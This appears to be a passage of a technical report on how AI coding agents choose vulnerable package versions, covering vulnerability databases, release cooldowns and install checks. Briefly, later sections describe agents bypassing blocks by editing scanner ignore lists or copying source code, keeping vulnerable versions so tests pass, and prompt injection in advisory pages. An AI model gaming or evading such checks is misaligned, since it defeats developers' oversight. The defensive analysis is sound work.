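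According to GitHub's documentation on the risks of its coding agent, the check covers only malware and vulnerabilities rated High or Critical. All three flaws in requests 2.31.0, the version that appears most often in model output, are rated medium, so an agent could add it and pass the check. The check also covers only newly introduced dependencies, so it doesn't warn an agent that leaves an old vulnerable package in place.

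Agents outside GitHub's cloud can use a separate lookup tool. On 5 May, GitHub (2026) released a preview of dependency scanning in its MCP Server, a program that connects agents to GitHub's services through a common standard. The agent sends its list of dependencies to the Advisory Database and gets back the affected packages, their severity and the recommended fixed versions. The agent can also run Dependabot, GitHub's dependency-updating service, on the developer's machine to compare all the project's dependencies before and after a change.

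This scan runs when the user asks for it. In GitHub's example prompt, the user asks the agent to scan the dependencies they have added and report which versions to upgrade to. A developer who didn't notice that the agent chose a version is unlikely to write such a prompt. GitHub's instructions for the tool again limit it to High and Critical vulnerabilities and malware. If a user asks about requests 2.31.0, an accurate answer based on this tool would be that it has no known High or Critical vulnerabilities, though it may have less severe ones.

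Some users don't have the tool. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, people who run the command-line version with their own model provider, without signing in to GitHub, can't use the MCP Server. An offline mode also disables the tool for fetching web pages. An agent in that mode has to work from memory or from vulnerability data already stored on the machine.

A feature with "security" in its name may not look anything up either. On 10 June, GitHub (2026) added a /security-review command to its command-line agent. The command has the model search recent code changes for 11 categories of problem, but it doesn't use Dependabot's data. One problem it reports is a dependency without a pinned version. Fixing that requires a version number, and an agent that supplied one from memory might well write requests==2.31.0.

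Sometimes the lookup happens before the agent starts. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) describes how developers can assign an alert about a vulnerable dependency to a coding agent. The alert already identifies the vulnerability, so the agent only has to upgrade the dependency and adapt the code. If attackers have compromised a package and no patched version exists, the agent can go back to the last version known to be safe. GitHub warns that the fixes can be incomplete or cause new problems.

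Claude Code and Codex can also query OSV themselves if they have internet access. A list of allowed sites that covers package registries may not include a vulnerability database, so a developer may have to add one. Even with access, the agent may not send the query. When Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, its support staff replied that "right now there's no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions".

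### PinTrace's test of remedies

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies on PinTrace's thousand tasks, again asking the ten models to write a version beside each import. First, they told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs. Second, they instead gave the models a safe version of each library in the task. Third, they gave them the same safe versions and descriptions of each library's functions. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

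| Model | No remedy | Told to avoid CVEs | Given safe versions | Given safe versions and function descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4 | 49.4 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
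| Qwen3-235B | 51.7 | 50.8 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7 | 36.8 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 19.1 | 17.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 51.7 | 49.9 | 27.6 | 26.6 |

Telling the models to avoid known CVEs changed little. Exposure fell slightly for six models and rose for four. Each model answered each task once, and two independent samples of a thousand tasks can differ by about four percentage points by chance. The margin here is probably somewhat smaller because the tasks were the same each time, so the 4.3-point rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be real. The other changes are too small to interpret.

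Telling models to avoid CVEs changed the code some of them wrote. Wang and colleagues also tested the remedies on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with tests. With this instruction in the prompt, the share of code that installed and passed a type check rose from 33% to 60% for Kimi-K2.5 and from 16% to 38% for Claude. These models may have chosen newer releases that install more easily but still have vulnerabilities.

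The models may also have left out more version numbers, in which case the researchers' program would have filled in the latest releases. Those usually install but can have CVEs. The study doesn't report how often models left out versions after the instruction, so it can't tell these explanations apart. It does show that a general request for safe versions is a poor substitute for vulnerability data.

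Supplying safe versions worked much better, reducing exposure to between 10.9% and 27.6% of tasks. Exposure fell by more than 30 percentage points for seven of the ten models. It fell least for Qwen3-30B, which, without any remedy, specified a version for only about a quarter of its library uses.

The researchers prepared the versions in advance from OSV and PyPI data. For 91.33% of the libraries, they chose the most recent release without a known CVE. The other 8.67% had no such release, so they chose the one with the fewest known CVEs, and even a model that followed the prompt perfectly would write a vulnerable version.

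Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the exposure to libraries that the models added on their own, because between 10% and 22% of the library versions in the models' code were vulnerable, while only 8.67% of libraries had no clean release. Models probably did add libraries, but the first percentage counts every use of a library, and the second counts each library once. If the libraries without a clean release are popular, they will account for more than 8.67% of uses. Django, for example, appears in 88 of the thousand tasks. Some models may also have ignored a version they were given. Wang and colleagues don't say how much each cause contributed.

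On BigCodeBench, supplying the versions also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's test pass rate from 7% to 46%, mainly because the packages now installed. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell slightly, from 49% to 47%. GPT-5.4 had little to gain because it had already named versions that installed.

Adding function descriptions made no consistent difference to security: exposure fell for five models and rose for five. This isn't surprising, because the descriptions contained no information about vulnerabilities. The researchers' program picked the 20 descriptions that shared the most relevant words with the programming question. Questions usually describe a goal without naming the functions needed to reach it, so some of the descriptions were probably irrelevant. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of retrieving advisories, which PinTrace did not test.

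The test of supplied versions was also easier than real use because the researchers used the same February 2026 records to choose the safe versions and to check the results, so no new vulnerability could appear in between. For the requests library, the supplied version was presumably 2.32.5, the newest clean release then. The temporary-file flaw became public on 25 March and affects 2.32.5, so a developer who kept using the February list would have had a version with a publicly known flaw within two months.

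The test was harder in another respect, because the list covered only the libraries that the researchers expected. An agent with a lookup tool can check every package it decides to use, including ones that nobody anticipated, but it has to make that check itself. Wang and colleagues put the right version in the prompt, so they showed that models can use the information but did not test whether an agent would look it up.

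### Whether agents use the data available to them

The closest evidence on whether agents look up current data without being told to comes from Sharma and colleagues' test of Claude Code and OpenCode. Both agents could reach the package registries, but they sometimes wrote old versions from memory without checking.

Sharma and colleagues then made the lookup compulsory. Their system, YUL, queries the registry for each dependency the agent wants to use and blocks the choice if it excludes the latest release. With YUL, 39 of the 42 runs in which Opus had made an outdated choice ended on the latest release, as did 52 of DeepSeek's 54. The agents could evidently use current versions when required to. However, the test checked whether they used the latest release, and a registry that lists releases doesn't necessarily show which ones have vulnerabilities.

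*VulnBump* (2026) measured what vulnerability data adds when an agent already knows that it has a security problem to fix. Each task starts from a real project with a vulnerable dependency, and the agent has to remove the vulnerability without breaking the build or the tests. The benchmark compared three agents that all used Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Agent | Build and tests passed and vulnerability removed |
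| --- | --- |
| Claude Code, unaided | 59.6% |
| Claude Code with a scan and recommended upgrade from Snyk | 77.5% |
| Snyk's Evo Remediation Agent | 90.2% |

Since the model was the same, Claude Code's 18-point improvement most likely came from the scan and the recommendation. The difference between Claude Code with the scan and Snyk's own agent must have another cause, such as the way Snyk's agent plans and checks its work. Besides looking up the fixed version, the agents sometimes had to adapt the project's code or resolve conflicts between packages.

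If *VulnBump* had checked only that packages installed, the project built and the tests passed, all three agents would have scored between 92.8% and 93.8%. Claude Code without the scan therefore left the vulnerability in place in about a third of the tasks while producing a project that passed these checks. One reason, which *VulnBump* calls "avoidance", is that the agent keeps the vulnerable version because upgrading is risky. A second lookup after the upgrade would catch these cases.

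Neither experiment measures how often an agent would consult a vulnerability database during ordinary work. YUL's agents had a registry but no special reason to think about security, while *VulnBump*'s agents had a vulnerability to fix from the start. To test this directly, researchers could give an agent a tool such as OSV, ask for a feature without mentioning security, and count how often it queried the tool before choosing a version. There seems to be no published result of this kind, though the benchmark that Singla and colleagues propose could provide one.

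## When the looked-up data is late, incomplete or malicious

An agent that looks up a version depends on how current and complete its source is, rather than on the age of its model's knowledge. In *VDB Woes*, the introduction to a series on the difficulty of running vulnerability databases, Jericho (2026) names slow updates, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common problems. Very recent data also carries a risk, because an attacker may have published the latest release of a package an hour ago.

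### Missing detail in the National Vulnerability Database

The NVD copies every published CVE record. NIST, the US standards agency that runs it, used to aim to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to every record, which it calls enrichment. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000 records, more than in any earlier year but about 6,000 fewer than the CVEs published that year. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich everything. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the three groups that now get priority:

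- vulnerabilities on CISA's KEV list
- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in critical software, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup systems

An open-source library counts as critical only in certain cases, such as when an operating system needs it to run. Many of the packages that agents install probably fall outside all three groups. Their vulnerabilities still get an NVD entry, but it is marked "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the same status to its backlog of unenriched records from before 1 March 2026. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment for a record, and NIST will schedule it "as resources allow".

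The NVD's API, the interface for programs, returns a different label for these records, "Deferred", according to NVD's *Vulnerability Status* page. An agent could misread this as a judgement that the flaw is unimportant. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) warns that deferred vulnerabilities can still be dangerous. Until April 2026, "Deferred" covered a large group of older records that NIST had already enriched, so the label has a different meaning in a copy of the database saved in March.

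The missing product lists cause the most trouble for automated tools. The NVD identifies software by CPE names, standardised strings that give the maker, product and version. For version 2.14.1 of Log4j, a Java logging library, the CPE name begins with cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1. Mandl and Mandl (2026) point out in *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* that the same component appears as log4j-core-2.14.1.jar on a computer and as org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core:2.14.1 in Maven, the Java package system. A scanner that relies on CPE names has to translate the file name into CPE form and compare it with the names in each NVD record. If a record has none, the scanner finds no match and raises no alert, even if the description mentions Log4j.

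A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* (2026) expects this to happen with critical vulnerabilities. The organisation that issues a CVE can reduce the problem by adding its own product data to the record. But most scanners and downstream databases read the NVD's copy of CVE records, so many tools inherit any gaps that remain, according to *Never Emitted* (2026).

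Missing severity scores can also hide vulnerabilities. ITPro's *Security experts claim the CVE Program isn’t up to scratch anymore* cites Sonatype research in which 64% of 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 lacked a score. A tool that shows only High and Critical vulnerabilities will omit these unless it also flags unscored ones for review.

### Sources that fill the gap

An agent can avoid CPE names for packages from a registry. OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database identify software by ecosystem, package name and version, so the earlier query for requests 2.31.0 works even if NIST has not enriched the matching CVE records.

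| Source | How it identifies software | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSV | Ecosystem, package name and version | For open-source packages |
| GitHub Advisory Database | Ecosystem, package name and version | For open-source packages, as a second source |
| The software maker's advisories | The maker's own product names and versions | For workarounds, and for fixes added to older releases |
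| NVD | CVE number and CPE names | For products outside package registries, such as firewalls, if the record has CPE names |

These sources don't list the same vulnerabilities. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* took 1,000 entries from OSV in March 2026, each pairing a vulnerability with a package version, and checked whether five other tools and databases reported them. GitHub's database returned 95% overall but 86% of the Python entries, missing 35 of 250. Sonatype's OSS Index returned 61% overall. The test can't measure what OSV misses, because OSV supplied the correct answers. GitHub also returned 931 findings that weren't in the OSV set, and some of these may be real vulnerabilities.

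In the same test, 47 of the 250 Python entries had no matching CVE. The NVD contains only CVEs, so it could not have listed them even before NIST cut back. An agent checking a Python package should therefore query both OSV and GitHub, which takes one extra request.

### What an empty result means

A vulnerability database lists known flaws and does not certify that anything is safe. Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, showed that a failed check can easily look like one that found no flaws. They gave seven scanners 16 small software inventories designed to test unusual cases, whose correct results were known in advance.

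One inventory identified a vulnerable component only by its CPE name. One scanner reported the vulnerability, one warned that it had not tested the component, and the other five gave no sign of a problem. Three of those five displayed the component, so a user would have assumed the scanner had checked it. Some makers updated their scanners after hearing about the results, and the inventories were deliberately awkward, so the test does not show how often scanners fail in ordinary use.

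An empty result doesn't prove that a CVE number is fake. It can also mean that the database doesn't list the flaw yet. At the end of February 2025, attackers were already trying to exploit CVE-2024-48248 while its CVE record was still reserved and empty, according to Plugin Vulnerabilities' *CVE Rule Allows MITRE to Hide When They Are Failing* (2025). The NVD leaves out reserved numbers, so an agent that looked this one up there would have got the same result as for a made-up number.

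In the first half of 2026, the security company Flashpoint collected 6,808 vulnerabilities, 31% of its total, before the NVD published them, according to its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Flashpoint sells early vulnerability data, so it has an interest in showing that the NVD is slow.

An agent can usually narrow down the reason for an empty result, and should report what it found:

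| Reason | How to check | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No known vulnerability | The registry lists this exact package and version, and the query works for other versions | "No known vulnerabilities in OSV or GitHub's database on 5 December 2026" |
| Not listed yet | The maker's advisories or changelog mention a security fix in a later version | "Not in the databases, but the changelog describes a security fix in the next version" |
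| Wrong name or version | The registry has no such package or version | "Not checked, because the name does not match a published package" |
| Outside the database | The software comes from another source, such as code copied into the project | "Not checked, because this database does not cover it" |

An agent can test a query by repeating it for an old version with a known flaw. If it gets an empty result for a new version of the Python package cryptography, it can query version 41.0.3, which should return CVE-2023-49083. If that result is empty too, the package name or ecosystem is probably wrong, or the connection is failing. This test won't detect a flaw that the database doesn't list yet.

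A warning should also name the untested component. Rosso and colleagues accepted a warning only if it identified the component and what was wrong with it. By that standard, an agent's report that "some packages could not be checked" is too vague, because the developer can't tell which ones to investigate.

Repeated checks can also miss records if the agent asks only for those published since its last check, because a record dated too early could fall outside the search. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports a fault in a system at MITRE, which runs the CVE Program and plans to retire the system in 2027. The agent can avoid missing such records by querying every installed version again.

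### New releases that attackers control

Looking up the latest version protects a project from old flaws, but it can also lead an agent to install malicious code. In a supply-chain attack, someone takes over a maintainer's account or a project's release process and publishes a harmful version under the package's usual name. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) counts three major cases in under two weeks of March 2026. The targets were axios, the JavaScript library for web requests; LiteLLM, a library for calling language models; and Trivy, one of the vulnerability scanners compared with OSV.

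The harmful axios release was available for about three hours. The security company Socket flagged it about six minutes after publication, according to Heffner in *patch fast let it bake*. A database query in the first few minutes would probably have returned nothing, because nobody had yet reported the attack. An agent that installed the release then could have looked up the latest version and its known vulnerabilities and still run the attacker's code.

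Testing the upgrade after installing it may be too late. On 11 July 2026 attackers published version 8.14.0 of jscrambler, another JavaScript package, with a script that ran during installation. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) explains that the attack worked even if the program never used the package. The script collected cloud passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI coding tools.

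Signed build records, known as provenance, don't reliably identify these releases either. These records show which project and build process produced a package, so they remain accurate even when attackers control the project's own release process. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions from August 2026 that all had valid provenance. Attackers abused release processes in this way again in November, when they added wallet-stealing code to bee-js, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026).

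A model's old knowledge gives some accidental protection here, because a version it learned about in training can't be one that an attacker published this morning. A rule like YUL's, which rejects any choice that excludes the latest release, removes this protection. During the three hours in March, such a rule by itself would have steered an agent away from safe axios releases.

### Release cooldowns

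A release cooldown blocks the installation of a new version until it has been public for a set time. William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for cooldowns in November 2025. He examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that in eight, the harmful release was available for less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have prevented most of the damage. A fourteen-day wait would have stopped all but one of the attacks.

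Package managers adopted the idea quickly. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, tracks their settings:

| Tool | Setting | First available | How to let an urgent fix through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | minimumReleaseAge | September 2025 | Add the package to a list of exceptions |
| uv (Python) | exclude-newer | December 2025, as a rolling period | Set a different limit for that package |
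| npm (JavaScript) | min-release-age | February 2026 | Add the package to a list of exceptions |
| Bundler (Ruby) | cooldown | June 2026 | Set the cooldown to 0 for one command |
| Hex (Elixir) | cooldown | Version 2.5 | Automatic if the installed version has an advisory |
| Dependabot | cooldown | July 2025, now three days by default | Automatic for security updates |

The pnpm, uv and npm settings in the table appeared after GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff, so an agent running on that model can't be expected to suggest them. It could also get them wrong, for example by mixing up units, since the pnpm setting is in minutes and the Bundler setting is in days. A developer should choose the cooldown and put it in the project's configuration, where it applies even if the model was trained before the setting existed.

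Cooldowns still don't cover every way of installing a package. Go has no cooldown for manual installs, so an agent that runs "go get" can fetch a version published ten minutes ago, even if Dependabot delays the project's automatic updates.

The evidence for cooldowns comes from a period when few people used them. insanitybit (2025) objects in *on dependency cooldowns* that Woodruff's ten cases can't show what would happen if everyone waited. Paterson objects on moral grounds in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install the release first and get hacked.

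Both objections are weaker if security companies find malicious releases by scanning them, without waiting for victims. Socket detected the malicious axios release within six minutes, which suggests that this is often possible, although attackers could respond by hiding their code better or delaying its effects. Some malicious packages already go unnoticed for much longer than any practical cooldown. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight that attackers had been publishing since August 2023.

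### Making an exception for security fixes

The more practical objection is that a cooldown delays fixes as well as attacks. Suppose a project used React 19.1.0 with a seven-day cooldown when the React team released 19.1.2 on 3 December 2025 to fix React2Shell. The project could not have installed the fix until 10 December, although attackers were exploiting the vulnerability within hours. On 11 December the team announced two more vulnerabilities, and the project would have had to wait again before installing the release that fixed them.

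One solution is to wait seven days unless an advisory names the new release as the fix for a vulnerability in the installed version.

| Release | Seven-day cooldown | Seven-day cooldown with the exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| React 19.1.2, the fix for React2Shell | Allowed on 10 December | Allowed on 3 December, because the advisory names it |
| The harmful axios release | Blocked, and gone after about three hours | Blocked, because no advisory names it as a fix |

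Most upgrades don't need the exception, because the conflict arises only when every fixed release is newer than the cooldown allows. Version 2.33.0 of requests, which fixes all three known flaws in 2.31.0, came out in March 2026, so by December an agent can install it under any of the cooldowns in the table. The agent still has to choose a fixed version that is old enough instead of automatically taking the newest one.

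An exception to the cooldown should cover only one version of a package. If an agent permanently exempts axios to install one urgent fix, the cooldown will no longer protect the project from a later hijacked release. Rust's package manager, Cargo, avoids this in its experimental cooldown feature. The developer requests an exact version, and Cargo records that choice in the lockfile without exempting later releases.

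Maintainers sometimes release a fix well before anyone publishes an advisory, so the exception doesn't apply and the project waits the full week. An attacker who controls a project's accounts might also publish a false advisory that names the harmful release as a fix. Requiring a matching entry in a database of staff-reviewed advisories makes this harder, but can delay a genuine fix.

### False and hostile text

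Advisories and web pages can also contain malicious instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved pages as text in the same prompt, so it may follow an instruction from a page as though the user had written it. For example, a page about a vulnerability could tell agents to download the fix from an attacker's website or turn off a security check. Pages about fixes normally include installation instructions, so a harmful instruction may not stand out.

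Other looked-up text is merely wrong. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs numbered in 2025 (Bettini, 2026, *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk*). Much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work or is misleading.

Roughly one in five of the year's CVEs therefore had at least one exploit, far more than the share that attackers use. An agent that treats published exploit code as evidence of attacks would rank far too many flaws as urgent. It should look for that evidence in a KEV list instead, and describe exploit code it hasn't tested as unconfirmed. Testing such code is risky, because a program presented as a demonstration of a flaw may attack the computer that runs it.

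Structured fields are safer than free text because an ordinary program can check them before the model sees them. Suppose a lookup tool returns 2.33.0 as the fixed version of requests. The program can check that the value is formatted as a version number, is listed on PyPI, and is higher than the installed version. An instruction to download something from another website would fail the first check. A false version number could pass all three, but the agent could then only install another published release of the same package. The cooldown would still apply unless the false record also triggered the exception.

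The lookup tool has to leave out the free text for this to work. OSV's records, for example, contain descriptions and web links as well as package names and version ranges. For a routine upgrade, the agent needs only the vulnerability's identifier, the affected and fixed versions, the severity and the dates.

Some decisions require an advisory's description, such as whether the temporary-file flaw in requests affects a particular program. A developer can have a separate model, without access to any tools, read that text and return only the name of the affected function. An ordinary program then checks that the function exists in the library and searches the project for it. A hostile advisory could still cause a wrong answer about whether the flaw affects the program, but the model that reads it can't install anything.

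## Checks outside the model

A vulnerability lookup protects a project only if the agent makes it. A check outside the model is an ordinary program that always compares each package version with a vulnerability database, so it treats a familiar package like cryptography 41.0.3 the same way as one the model has never encountered.

Relying on the agent to notice problems gives uneven results. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested whether agents would detect harmful instructions in a project's setup documentation. With the same model and attack, the agent detected them in 10 of 10 runs under one harness (the program that carries out the model's commands) and in 9 of 30 under another. On other attacks, the second harness had the higher detection rate. The study recommends a gate that verifies package names, sources and versions before an install command runs, because neither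 a stronger model nor a better prompt can replace one.

### Where a check can act

| Check | What it examines | When it acts | What it blocks | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install command | The packages being installed | Before the package manager runs | The installation | Versions typed straight into a file |
| Pull request | Changes to manifests and lockfiles | Before the change is merged | The merge | Vulnerable packages the project already had |
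| Package registry | Each request for a package | Before the download | The download | Packages from other sources, or saved on the machine |
| Deployment | The finished build | Before users get it | The release | Flaws that nobody has published yet |
| Repeated scan | Versions already in use | On a schedule, or when an advisory appears | Nothing, but it alerts someone | Software missing from the inventory |

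Many checks on the install command look only for malware. Sharma and colleagues describe them as wrappers around the package manager that block any package a malware database flags. Such a check would allow Requests 2.31.0, which has known flaws but isn't malicious. These checks also miss GitHub Actions, which has no install command. YUL covers GitHub Actions by checking the manifest when the agent writes it.

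A check on the pull request covers people as well as agents, whatever tools they used. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) recommends one because most of the vulnerable versions that agents chose already had a patched alternative. When the study's program couldn't read a manifest reliably, it recorded no dependency changes. That is a cautious choice for a study, but a security check that did the same could miss a vulnerable dependency. The check should instead stop the merge and report the unreadable file.

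Public registries rarely block a version because it has a vulnerability. Even a yanked release such as requests 2.32.0 stays available to projects that pin it. A company can run its own registry between its developers and the public one, and block versions with serious advisories. This stops an agent from installing them even if it has skipped every earlier check, unless it downloads the package from somewhere else.

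*VibeGuard* (2026) describes a gate between building a program and publishing it. The gate inspects the files that would ship and blocks publication if they break a policy. It's useful because agents often write loose version ranges and may not save a lockfile, so the finished build can contain a release that nobody saw in the pull request.

### One blocked change

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 an agent tries to write requests==2.31.0 in requirements.txt. A hook, a small program that the harness runs before saving the file, sends the package and version to OSV. OSV returns three flaws, so the hook refuses to save the file and gives the agent this message:

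```
Blocked: requests 2.31.0 (PyPI) has 3 known vulnerabilities.
  CVE-2024-35195   fixed in 2.32.0
  CVE-2024-47081   fixed in 2.32.4
  CVE-2026-25645   fixed in 2.33.0
Choose 2.33.0 or later. Source: OSV, 5 December 2026, 10:14 UTC.
```

The agent tries again with requests==2.33.0. The hook queries OSV for that version too and saves the file if the query returns no results. The agent then installs the package and runs the project's tests.

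The message includes everything the model needs, so it doesn't matter whether the flaws came before or after the training cutoff. A refusal without those details would be much less useful, because the agent might guess the next version number or choose the withdrawn 2.32.0. The hook's severity threshold also matters. If it had blocked only High and Critical flaws, as GitHub's check does, it would have allowed the file to be saved on the first attempt.

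Sharma and colleagues found with YUL that agents respond well to this kind of block when it concerns old versions. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for blocks based on vulnerabilities, where the safe version may be harder to install.

### How the loop fails

A warning is weaker than a block because the agent can read it and carry on. It may also come too late. The malicious jscrambler release ran its script during installation, so a warning after installation would not have stopped the script.

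An agent can also bypass a block by changing the rules. Most scanners let a project list vulnerabilities to ignore, and an agent told to make the checks pass could add an entry to that list. The rules should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit them, or changes to them should require a person's approval. Each exception should also have a reason and an end date.

Sometimes no permitted version exists, as with about 13% of the agents' vulnerable choices in the Purdue study. If the check offers no alternative, an agent might copy the library's source code into the project, which keeps the flaw but removes the version number that the check looks for. Better alternatives are to apply a documented workaround, use another package or ask a person to decide.

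An upgrade that breaks the build causes a different deadlock, because the safe version fails the tests and the old one fails the check. This is likely to be common, since many of the vulnerable versions that agents chose needed a major upgrade to fix. Some agents in *VulnBump* kept the vulnerable version, but a blocked agent can't do that, so the loop needs a limit on attempts. Once the agent reaches the limit, a person gets both error messages.

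### Alarms about code that never runs

A library's version can match an advisory even if the program never uses the vulnerable part of the library. Zhou and colleagues checked projects by hand and found that, for this and other reasons, 92.0% of the alarms from scanners that work from a software inventory were false (*When Static Reachability Says No*, 2026). Checking whether the program used the vulnerable functions removed 61.9% of the false alarms. Out of 100 alarms, that would leave about 35 false ones and 8 real ones, so about four in five of the remaining alarms would still be false.

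Other tests of this filter, called reachability analysis, have had better results. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) traced function calls in 12 popular Go projects and kept only 31 of 121 reported vulnerabilities. *SCARVA* (2026) cites a tool, VulTracer, that removed 94% of the false positives from npm's built-in scanner. The Go test depended on a database that lists affected functions in machine-readable form. Most advisories elsewhere lack such a list, so someone has to identify the functions by hand.

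Reachable vulnerable code may still be harmless. In an example from *SCARVA*, MongoDB contains vulnerable code from the compression library Brotli and has a path to it, but the default settings never select it. A verdict of "not reachable" can also be wrong, and this error is more dangerous because it gives people a reason to stop looking. *When Static Reachability Says No* compared such verdicts for Python programs with what the programs did when they ran. It traced the errors to function calls missing from the analysis tool's map of the code.

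These false alarms matter less when an agent is adding a package. Choosing requests 2.33.0 over 2.31.0 adds almost no work to a new project, even if the project never calls extract_zipped_paths(), but replacing a package throughout an old program can take days. A team can therefore block agents from adding any vulnerable version and use reachability only to decide which existing packages to upgrade first.

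### Whether agents' own repairs work

If no fixed release exists, an agent may try to write the fix itself, which is much harder than changing a version number. The best-known test of this is the FLAWED study ("Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects"), described in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password. They chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. All six came out between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each one needed changes in several files, functions or code paths.

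The models were ChatGPT 5.5, running in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code. Each worked in three ways: writing a patch in one attempt, revising it with feedback from a validator, and exploring freely. The researchers paired each way with nine prompts, some containing wrong information, and ran every combination 20 times. That gave 540 patches per model for each vulnerability, or 6,480 in all. Both models then graded every patch against the real fix, and the researchers averaged their grades.

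1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results, after excluding 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the real fix:

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the vulnerability without harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left it unfixed, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

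The share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompt contained only correct guidance and 15% when it contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. For the flaw in Spring AI, a Java library, the models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input but left in place the unsafe component that evaluated it. Other inputs might still reach that component, so a sound fix would have replaced it.

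The security company Trail of Bits published a detailed criticism of the study in September 2026. It has an interest in the dispute, since it writes patches with agents in a joint project with OpenAI and the study had criticised one of those patches. It accepted that criticism but objected to the 26% figure for several reasons. Two of the nine prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix, and over a third of the trials didn't allow them to build or run the code. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% to 60% across the six vulnerabilities, so a different six could have given a very different average.

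The misleading prompts explain only a small part of the low figure. They accounted for 22% of the data, and if their clean-fix rate was the 15% that 1Password gives for wrong information, excluding them would raise the average to about 29%. The ban on testing may matter more. Trail of Bits looked only at trials where agents could run code and weren't told to apply the wrong fix, and found that 86% of the patches blocked the supplied exploit, though such a patch can still leave other routes to the same flaw open.

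The grading is a more serious weakness, and it makes the exact rates doubtful. When models graded their own patches, they agreed with human reviewers on the full outcome in 65.9% of the cases that people checked. Some grades wrongly penalised intended changes in behaviour, and the automated grader caught only 24 of 248 patches that repeated a mistake in Linux's own fix.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, found the same kind of problem without using models as graders. They moved 213 vulnerabilities from C and C++ programs into altered code, so that an agent couldn't succeed by repeating a fix it had learned in training. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' own. The researchers ran each patched program on many related attacks and on harmless inputs, and compared the results with those from a correct fix.

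The three best agents stopped the supplied exploit in over 97% of tasks but solved only 57% to 59%. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and spending more money per task hardly helped. The most common fault was adding a narrow guard where the program crashed without fixing the cause. One agent prevented a crash by deleting the whole feature that contained it.

Both tests concentrate on hard cases. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for developers, Wheeler points out that many fixes involve only a few neighbouring lines and that AI can be especially good at these. People make mistakes too, and in Trail of Bits' own records, 12.5% of developers' first fixes for 2,265 reported vulnerabilities were incomplete, although agents weren't tested on the same tasks.

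When a dependency is vulnerable, an agent should install the maintainers' fixed release if one exists. If the agent has to write a patch, a passing build and a blocked exploit aren't enough evidence that the flaw is fixed. Trail of Bits has published instructions that require an agent to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, then try to reach the same flaw by another route. A person who knows the program should still review the patch.

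### When a correct decision expires

Requests 2.32.5 would have passed every check described here until OSV published the temporary-file flaw. Publication changed nothing in the projects that used that version, so no install command or pull request would have triggered a new check.

Suppose, for illustration, that each package has a 2% chance of a new advisory each month. A project of ordinary size, with 50 packages, then gets an average of one new advisory a month.

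Rechecking needs a record of what the first check examined:

```
{"package": "requests", "ecosystem": "PyPI", "version": "2.32.5",
 "source": "OSV", "checked": "2026-03-24T09:00:00Z", "found": []}
```

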